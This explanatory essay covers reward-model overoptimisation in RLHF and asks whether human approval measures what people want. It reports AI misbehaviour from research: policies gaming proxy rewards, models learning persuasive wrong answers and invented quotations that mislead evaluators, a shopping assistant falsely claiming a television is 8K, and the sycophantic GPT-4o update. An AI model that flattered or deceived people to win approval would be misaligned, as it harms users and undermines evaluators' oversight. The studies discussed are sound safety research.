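In Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues tested for overoptimisation by training two reward models, each on half of their comparisons. They trained policies against one model and scored the responses with the other. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the one not used for training gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both models learn from their data, such as a bias towards longer responses.

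The researchers also noticed that a policy's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Their explanation is that a small change to the policy, of size ε, changes the average score in proportion to ε. The divergence grows only in proportion to ε², because it is at its minimum when the two policies agree. For small changes towards the best policy, this gives

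gain in score ≈ s · √(2 · KL)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores under the reference policy. In the barking-dog example, s is 0.90. A divergence of 0.31 therefore predicts a gain of 0.71, and the actual gain at β = 1 is 0.67.

Bai and colleagues suggest that as long as this relation holds, training may mostly be selecting among behaviours the policy already has. But the relation describes the reward model's score, so it can't be used to predict when true quality will start to fall.

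### Measuring the fall

To see the fall, researchers must measure true quality throughout training, and paying people for that many judgements is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as true quality. They used its preferences on 90,000 pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

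The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gold score's gain over the starting policy, they fitted two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Best-of-n uses the proxy to pick one of n responses. The constant a measures the early gain, and b measures the damage that builds up later. For best-of-n, the gain R peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, R returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

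Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, still held at 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from patterns that hold in the training comparisons but break down outside them. For example, longer answers may be better at every length in the training data but worse beyond some greater length. Random noise in the scores would not explain the fall. If a score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true value on average, so the true value rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

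Optimising against larger proxies did less damage. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* worked for every proxy size, while *b* shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. More comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as much data helped substantially, while training on the same data four times made no difference.

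A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. One might have expected a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner. The researchers tried only two policy sizes and caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. Stopping early is useful by itself, but a team can't use the proxy's score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after the gold score peaks. Instead, people or a reward model trained on separate comparisons must judge samples from several stages of training.

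The gold model, which stands in for people, may be easier for the proxies to imitate than a group of human labelers, because its scores are consistent and it is the same kind of network as the proxies. The set-up also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what they want.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

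√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed. In their theory, each response has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. The best of N such draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so the gain can't grow faster than that. Once K passes roughly log M, more divergence brings no benefit, because the learner has no more information to use.

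The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as many comparisons would justify about twice the divergence. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. This experiment can therefore hardly distinguish the two logarithmic forms, although √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better when the labels contained no noise.

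The theory omits most of what makes reward models useful because it treats every response's value as independent, so learning that one insult is bad doesn't help predict whether the next one is. It also gives the learner the best possible estimate of each value, so optimising too hard wastes effort but doesn't lower quality. The theory can therefore explain why gains level off, but a decline requires systematic errors like the one about D. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and they leave tests with human preferences and policy training for later.

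### When a KL penalty protects

The KL penalty limits the effect of scoring errors by penalising the policy for giving much more probability to responses that the reference policy rarely writes. If all scores lie within 4 points of each other, as in the barking-dog example, the formula for the best policy implies that no response can become more than e^(4/β) times as common as it was under the reference policy. That limit is about 55 at β = 1, so a response that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts stays rare even if its score is far too high. At β = 0.25 the limit is nearly 9 million, which is too high to guarantee that such a response stays rare.

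Without a limit on the scores, even a tiny average error in the reward model guarantees very little about how the trained policy will behave. Suppose the reference policy writes some worthless reply once in a million attempts. At β = 1, a score of 14.4 would make that reply half of everything the trained policy writes. Because the reference policy writes it so rarely, this mistake adds only about 0.000014 to the reward model's average error. A reply a thousand times rarer would need a score of 21.3, and would add even less to the average error.

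So for any fixed β, a reward model with an arbitrarily small average error can still produce a policy with large regret, that is, one far worse than the best policy. The argument assumes that the error is averaged over the reference policy's responses and that the reward model can give any response any score. This is a worst case, and doesn't show that trained networks often make such mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite a related result by Zhu and colleagues for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. A policy trained on the most likely weights can fail, but one trained on cautious estimates succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant features well enough.

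The outcome depends on how quickly errors in the score become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. Light-tailed errors, such as those on a bell curve, become rare very quickly, while heavy-tailed errors become rare slowly enough that enormous ones remain possible.

Suppose an error of size t has probability 1/t². An error of a million points then has probability one in a trillion. A policy that moves 0.1% of its probability to such responses gains 1,000 points of average score, for a KL divergence of only about 0.02. The other 99.9% of its responses are the same as before, so the policy is no more useful. If errors instead follow a bell curve, a 10-point error is already so rare that moving probability to such responses adds several times more to the KL penalty than to the score when β = 1.

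Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the base model. They also show that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty leads to policies with arbitrarily high true utility. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they note that heavy tails are common elsewhere and could appear in future rewards.

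However, light tails can't be enough by themselves. The errors in the barking-dog example have no tail, since the largest is 3.5 points, yet relaxing the penalty still ruined the policy. No reply was better than A, and the one large error was on a bad reply. The reassuring result can only apply where better responses remain to be found and the errors aren't concentrated on bad ones.

### Unfamiliar prompts and small reward models

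*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained open reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable and sometimes made it collapse, so they used only prompts from the reward model's preference data. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, after finding that mathematics prompts during RLHF lowered accuracy on a competition test by 2%. Restricting the prompts in this way loses much of the benefit of training on unlabeled prompts.

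Larger reward models were more reliable on unfamiliar responses. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes, the smallest, also with 7 billion parameters, tended to score longer answers higher, and the policy's answers grew longer. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths were much more stable, and the policy did best on ArenaHard, a chat test, after scores were corrected for style.

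Several adjustments made the small reward model usable for longer. The table shows the step at which each run produced its best policy before collapsing. Bounding the rewards means squeezing each batch of scores between −1 and 1, so one extreme score can't dominate an update.

| Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Best step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
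| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty, loss averaged within each response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Bounding the rewards allowed 400 more training steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score, but the score corrected for style fell slightly. Much of the policy's gain in those steps may therefore have been in style. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, training was stable without a KL penalty or bounded rewards, and the results were about as good.

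Even with that reward model, RLHF lowered scores on IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as word limits, by 12 to 21 points, while raising ArenaHard scores by 18 to 20 points. Wang and colleagues think the main cause of the drop was overlap between the training and test prompts, and that the reward model also favoured qualities that conflict with strict limits. They recovered the loss in the next stage, where a program checked whether responses met the instructions.

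A larger reward model also doesn't guarantee a much better policy. Hou and colleagues got only modest gains from replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion one.

Developers disagree about when to run RLHF in a longer training recipe. Chang and colleagues run it last, partly to limit how long the model trains on a reward it can game. Wang and colleagues run it first because it made their models less repetitive and less wordy, which helped later training in mathematics and code. The two recipes differ in too many other ways to show which order is safer.

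### Disagreement as a warning

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) sorts many remedies for overoptimisation into two groups. Some adjust the score where the reward model is uncertain, and others retrain the reward model.

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models for the same task, and see where they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three earlier rules for combining their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models all score A at 1.5. In one case they score D at 3, 1 and −1, and in another they all score it at 3.

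| Rule | A | D, if the models disagree | D, if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Lowest | 1.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.5 | −0.33 | 3.0 |

Every rule puts A ahead of D when the models disagree, but none does when they share the error. Models that started from the same pretrained network are likely to share errors because they have the same features available. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews research in which ensembles were more robust when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. However, pretraining several networks is expensive, and even these ensembles have some failures that every member shares.

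Disagreement among an ensemble's members can also be a poor guide to error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its mistakes. Using that uncertainty to choose which pairs to label next worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members being too similar, since all were fine-tuned from the same language model.

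*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards, then deriving an adjusted score from it for ordinary reinforcement learning. This gives a more principled reason for the size of the adjustment. But the distribution still has to be wide where the reward model is wrong. If the model gives flattery too high a reward with little uncertainty, the adjusted score will be too high as well.

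Subtracting uncertainty from the score can provably prevent overoptimisation under suitable assumptions, but *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes such methods as rarely applicable. Their guarantees usually rely on a formula that deducts a lot when a response's features hardly varied in the comparisons, and this formula gives little guidance for modern language models. Deducting from the scores of unfamiliar responses also penalises unusually good ones.

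### Fresh comparisons

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses addresses the problem more directly. D appears about 0.2% of the time in pairs drawn from the barking-dog reference policy, but about 13% of the time in pairs drawn from the policy trained at β = 0.5. After training, the reward model's worst mistake is therefore common enough for labelers to notice and correct.

Roughly once a week, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current policy, added the results to their existing data, and trained a new reward model and policy. To check that the benefit didn't come merely from having more data, they compared policies trained with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only the original kind of comparison, while two-thirds of the other came from improved policies or from responses that a reward model had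 selected. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed dataset.

The fitted curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how much repetition could help. If a team covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Four rounds would add about 1.4·b·d to the result of a single round. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances of the rounds sum to the total. They didn't test it, and it must fail for a very large number of rounds, because each round would then cover a short distance, where the curve fails.

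Later rounds of preference training probably become harder. Bai and colleagues' updated reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on the original comparisons but only 67% on comparisons between responses from the newer policies, because good responses are harder to tell apart. RLHF also makes responses less varied, which leaves labelers with less to compare. The researchers partly made up for this by collecting responses from several versions of the policy at once.

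New comparisons will lower D's score only if labelers prefer practical advice to flattery.

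## Whether approval measures what people want

If a reward model predicted labelers' choices perfectly, even on the odd responses that heavy training produces, the policy would have no scoring errors to exploit. But a high score would still mean only that labelers would approve of the response.

People can approve of a response that doesn't help them. Labelers may overlook a fault, or like advice that later turns out badly. They also disagree with one another, and some researchers doubt that an assistant should aim to satisfy preferences at all.

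### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

For the questions, they trained one policy against a reward model specialised in judging such arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to people's votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, their evaluators had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

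The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and ten students had ten minutes per program. All of them earned more for correct judgments.

| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often evaluators accepted an output | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
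| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the policies' accuracy, yet evaluators accepted more of their outputs. Readers chose between only two answers, so their error rate of 58.5% was worse than guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain these results, because readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and students spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs.

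The policies had become more persuasive in several ways. Before RLHF, a policy might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the slips that students usually looked for, such as reading past the end of a list. One passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the original benchmark's tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the policies got more answers right and misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward seems to have been the cause.

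However, the experiment has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that its training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000, so the policy had no way to find the right answer to most questions. Neither reward model was given any of the story. When they ran the original code themselves, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. With this setup, training could still make the policy more persuasive but hardly more accurate.

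Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the general reward model the full stories. They also switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell during training, so the cuts don't fully explain the earlier fall. They didn't rerun the specialised reward model or repeat the human study. In the programming task, training had cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

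Wen and colleagues reply that people with limited time can't check long documents either, and that they hid the story from the specialised reward model to imitate this. The reply is somewhat convincing here, because even a perfect predictor of hurried readers' approval would reward a persuasive mistake. But the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, because when a policy can find the right answer, giving it is a more straightforward way to win approval than inventing quotations.

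Giving labelers more time, a search engine or an AI critic should narrow this gap. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI help for evaluators doesn't test that help on subtle, misleading errors. None of this help would be enough when a response contains no error but causes harm later.

### Pleasing now, harmful later

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

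OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

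Approval also failed as a safety check. Before launch, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block launches over such concerns even when user tests look good.

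OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs-up ratings may have contributed more or less than it suggested. The episode is also better evidence about quick user ratings than about RLHF in general. A labeler who compares two replies to a stranger has less reason to enjoy the flattery, although the earlier work on sycophancy found that labelers' choices also favour agreement somewhat.

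Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how such advice affects people. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but eleven leading models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

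Next, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had set up either to be sycophantic or not to be. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

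In a separate experiment, 804 people read about a hypothetical conflict and imagined themselves as the person asking for advice. The sycophantic reply raised their ratings of how right that person was by 62%, and they again rated it 9% higher in quality.

A reward model that perfectly predicted these quality ratings would score the sycophantic adviser higher. It is harder to say whether that adviser harmed people, because the researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not what people later did. They also asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live experiment, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The hypothetical conflicts avoid this problem, because forum readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, but nobody in that experiment had a relationship at stake.

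One way to reduce the gap is to ask for approval after the consequences are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that a rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, so an assistant can raise its rating by making those expectations too optimistic. In their method, a language model simulates what the user does and how it turns out, and the evaluator rates the assistant only after seeing the result. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

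They tried this with a shopping assistant. It could see the features of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them and then buy one or none. The researchers scored the customer's true benefit as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the feature the customer needed
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid (paying $800 when a $600 model would do gives 0.75)

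Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, but none of the three on offer is 8K. An honest assistant leaves the customer with a utility of 0, while one that falsely says the first television is 8K makes a sale and gets a good rating but leaves the customer with a utility of −1. In one of the researchers' examples, a policy trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the policy trained with hindsight said that none did.

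As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but true benefit fell below zero, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. When the model was trained on hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction and true benefit rose together. Hindsight training on shopping alone also improved the model's scores on general tests of truthfulness, while training on immediate ratings lowered them below the original model's.

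Llama 3.1 70B simulated the evaluators and customers in this training, and it may be easier to fool than people, or fooled by different things. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with real participants, who got better outcomes with the hindsight-trained assistant and were more satisfied with it.

The method suits shopping unusually well because whether a television has 8K resolution is a clear fact that the buyer will discover. Someone who ends a friendship on an assistant's advice never learns how an apology would have gone, and may remain happy with the advice. For personal questions, later approval is probably better evidence than immediate approval, but people can keep approving of bad advice for years.

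### One score for people who disagree

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. People disagree even about toxicity. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators' identities and beliefs affect which posts they rate as toxic. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic.

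An ordinary reward model is given the prompt and the response but not the identity of the labeler. When labelers disagree, it can't predict them all correctly, so it has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that the usual training loss combines them by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers it to another response, averaged over the other responses.

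Suppose three people compare four wedding toasts. Ana and Ben like sharp jokes about the groom. Chloe finds them insulting and ranks the toast that contains them last. They compare every pair equally often, and the last column shows the scores that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Toast | Ana's and Ben's rank | Chloe's rank | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp jokes | 1 | 4 | 67% | 0.62 |
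| Gentle jokes | 2 | 1 | 78% | 1.06 |
| Plain good wishes | 3 | 2 | 44% | −0.23 |
| Famous quotations | 4 | 3 | 11% | −1.71 |

The toast with gentle jokes beats the one with sharp jokes for one person in three and beats each of the other two for everyone, so its Borda count is (1/3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 78%. It gets the highest score even though the sharp toast beats each of the other three by two votes to one. The fitted scores predict that 61% of people would choose gentle jokes over sharp ones, when only 33% do, and more data from the same three people wouldn't correct that prediction.

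The result also depends on toasts that nobody would choose. If the three people compared only the two joking toasts, the sharp one would win. Adding the good wishes and the quotations reverses the order, because Chloe ranks both above the sharp jokes. Ana could reverse it again by pretending to like the gentle jokes least, which would give the sharp toast the highest Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out more generally that labelers have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

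Borda's choice is reasonable here because nobody ranks the gentle toast below second, while the majority's favourite would insult a third of the audience. The method is more troubling when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less.

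If, for example, 80% of students gain 1 point each from the other content and 20% lose 10 points each by not hearing about the grant, the average student loses 1.2 points. Yet the other content wins 80% of comparisons, because each comparison counts equally however much the student gains or loses. Fitting a model to numerical ratings with squared error would recover the average benefit if all the students could rate their own benefit on the same scale.

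The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly from every pair in a fixed set, and a model that can give any response any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) contrasts this with real RLHF, where the possible responses form a vast space and the policy changes as data comes in. Real reward models may therefore follow the Borda count only loosely. But the toasts still illustrate that developers influence how disagreements turn out when they choose which responses to show labelers.

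Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. When they trained such a model on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it could identify where the two criteria conflicted, even though the comparisons weren't labelled by criterion. Penalising responses with a wide range of scores made the model much less likely to prefer jailbroken ones. A developer can use this method to detect that people or criteria disagree, but still has to decide which should prevail.

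Some disagreement disappears if users say what they want. A reward model can favour sharp jokes for Ana and gentle ones for Chloe if each asks for them in the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well reward models adjust to such requests. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail, then wrote a prompt to match each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

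A reward model succeeded if it gave the matching response the highest of the four scores, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The best of 24 reward models, Qwen3-235B, succeeded 49.27% of the time. It is a large general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to rank the responses, and it kept the same ranking across three wordings of the same request only 16.34% of the time. A much smaller reward model trained on comparisons was almost as accurate, at 49.16%, and kept its ranking 57.95% of the time.

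These failures have a different cause from the wedding toasts. Each prompt makes clear which style the user wants, so a single scoring rule could get every task right, but the reward models don't adjust enough to the request. However, language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and people checked only a fifth of the tasks, so some of the errors may be in the test. The test also covers only style preferences in English, and Zhou and Li didn't train any policies with these reward models.

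Users often don't state their preferences, so a reward model would have to infer them from earlier choices. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove that a single-layer network given only a new person's comparisons can keep making errors about that person, however many comparisons it sees. In their theory, adding how long the person took to choose solves this, because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. The proof doesn't cover larger networks, which might not need the extra information.

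### Preferences or standards

Even if people were better informed and their views were combined more fairly, the target would still be their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is the wrong target. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, rather than having a complete ranking of outcomes that their choices reveal. These preferences also change over time and between situations. Some values may have no common scale. For example, a person may have no fixed rate for trading honesty against a friend's feelings, but a reward model that gives every response one number has to use some rate.

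They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by the people with a stake in each system. A tutor who writes a student's essays might get excellent ratings and still be a bad tutor. A system that edits essays for a publisher has a different role, so it could reasonably do much more of the writing. Under this proposal, no single ranking has to represent all of humanity.

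RLHF may already be closer to collecting judgments of quality than its name suggests. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises the argument that labelers mostly judge whether a response is good of its kind, not whether they would want it themselves. For example, a labeler can pick the better of two summaries of a tax form without wanting to read either. OpenAI mixed the two questions in its guidance for InstructGPT by also asking labelers, in borderline cases, which response they would rather receive.

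Defenders of using preferences can reply that relying on people's choices presumes the least about what is good for them. If a user keeps choosing short answers, a developer can provide them without deciding how much that person ought to read. If developers use a standard instead, somebody has to write it, and "a good assistant" could come to mean one that suits its developer or lectures adults about how to live. Negotiating the standard doesn't entirely avoid relying on preferences, because a developer has to ask people whether they accept it, and their answers are preferences too.

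This is a good argument for consulting preferences, but it doesn't show that an assistant should maximise them. Inferring preferences from behaviour also requires assumptions about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann on this problem. The same choices could come from someone who pursues their goals imperfectly or from someone who consistently acts against them. The second possibility is absurd, but the choices alone don't rule it out. A developer who treats a quick thumbs-up as a considered judgement makes a much more doubtful assumption.

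The disagreement matters most when a user's preference conflicts with the assistant's role. A user who has quarrelled with her sister may want to hear that she was right, while the assistant's role as an adviser might require it to raise the sister's side of the story. A defender of preferences could agree, arguing that the user would have chosen an honest adviser if asked before the quarrel. In cases like this, both views recommend the same reply for different reasons.

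A user's considered preference and the standards for the assistant's role can recommend different replies. If the user understands that the assistant flatters her, has thought about it and still wants it to continue, her considered preference favours flattery. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the answer would depend on whether the role's standards permit it, and other people, perhaps including her sister, would have a say in those standards. It isn't obvious that they should be able to overrule her about a private conversation. The case for giving them a say is stronger when the advice affects someone else.

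OpenAI had to make a similar choice about an update to GPT-4o. Test users liked the update, but OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it because it was sycophantic. The Model Spec didn't prevent the mistake, because OpenAI had no test of whether the update met that standard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review and research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one claim. Their proposal leaves developers with much the same practical work. People still have to judge whether a response meets a standard, and they can still miss errors or disagree about what the standard requires. However, a clear standard helps labelers answer the same question and gives critics something specific to dispute.

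### What a test would have to measure

To find out whether approval tracks what people want, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on approval. More comparisons from the same kind of labelers aren't enough, because a reward model with the same blind spots would pass. Researchers also need to train a policy on approval and measure it repeatedly, because approval might track benefit well among ordinary responses but stop tracking it once a policy has been trained to get approval.

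Wen and colleagues come closest to such a test for factual questions. They compared real people's verdicts with known answers before and after RLHF. Chandna and colleagues repeated only the training, so the next step is to repeat the original human study with full stories and the newer policy model. If evaluators still accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, missing text could not explain it.

Liang and colleagues studied advice by measuring what participants gained and how often they regretted their decisions, but the decisions were simple and had a clear best answer. Cheng and colleagues studied conflicts that mattered to the participants, but they deliberately made one version of the model sycophantic instead of training it on participants' ratings. Their results show which version people reward, but not how sycophantic RLHF would make a model.

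A more complete experiment could train one assistant on users' immediate ratings and save copies of it at several stages of training. People with real decisions to make would each get advice from a randomly chosen copy. They would rate the advice immediately, then report a month later what they had done, how it had turned out and whether they would want similar advice again. Experts with enough time would check any factual claims without seeing the ratings.

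If later copies got higher immediate ratings but worse reports a month later, the researchers could see roughly how far training had gone before the ratings became misleading. They should also report the results separately for people with different needs and beliefs, because a small benefit to most users could hide a large loss to a few. For advice about a quarrel, they would also need to hear from the other person, who doesn't rate the assistant.
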